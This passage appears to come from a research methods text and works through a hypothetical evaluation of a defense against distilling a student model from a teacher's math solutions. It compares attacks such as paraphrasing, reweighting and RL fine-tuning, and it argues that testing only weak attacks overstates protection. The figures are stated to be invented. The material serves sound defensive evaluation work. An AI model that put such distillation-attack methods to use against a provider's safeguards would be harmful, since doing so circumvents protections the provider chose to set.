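Suppose a provider's defense replaces some steps in each math solution with vague remarks, which lowers the teacher's accuracy from 88% to 84%. The attacker knows how the defense works and has 5,000 prompts, 10,000 calls and text-only access. The researcher chooses attack settings on 500 problems and scores the students on 1,300 others. All the numbers here are invented.

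| Attack | Without the teacher (%) | Undefended replies (%) | Defended replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10 | 58 | 30 |
| Paraphrasing | 10 | 55 | 26 |
| Retries, keeping right answers | 10 | 59 | 37 |
| Reweighting | 10 | 58 | 41 |
| Naive, then RL | 35 | 62 | 50 |
| Reweighting, then RL | 35 | 62 | 55 |

A paper that included only the first two rows would report 28 points of protection and say that the defense withstood an adaptive attack. Customers lose four points, so the defense would appear to provide seven points of protection for each point they lose.

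In the full table, an attacker who can't run RL reaches 41% on defended replies and could have reached 59% on undefended ones, so the defense takes away 18 points. With RL, the best scores are 55% on defended replies and 62% on undefended ones, so the protection falls to 7 points and the trade to less than two to one. The attacker with RL keeps $(55-35)/(62-35)$, or 74%, of what the teacher could have added, whereas the naive attacker kept 42%.

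If training runs vary as much as they did for the ADS students of Allouah and colleagues, the 7-point result would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way with three seeds. If a student from another model family gives 11 points, the provider should plan on the lower figure, because it can't choose which student the attacker uses.

The researcher would then report that, on these math problems and under this threat model, the defense provides at most about 7 points of protection and lowers teacher accuracy by four points. The researcher would also report that nobody tried using a stronger model to fill in the missing steps, a longer RL run, or any task other than math. Filling in the missing steps is the most obvious attack on this defense, so it should be tested next.
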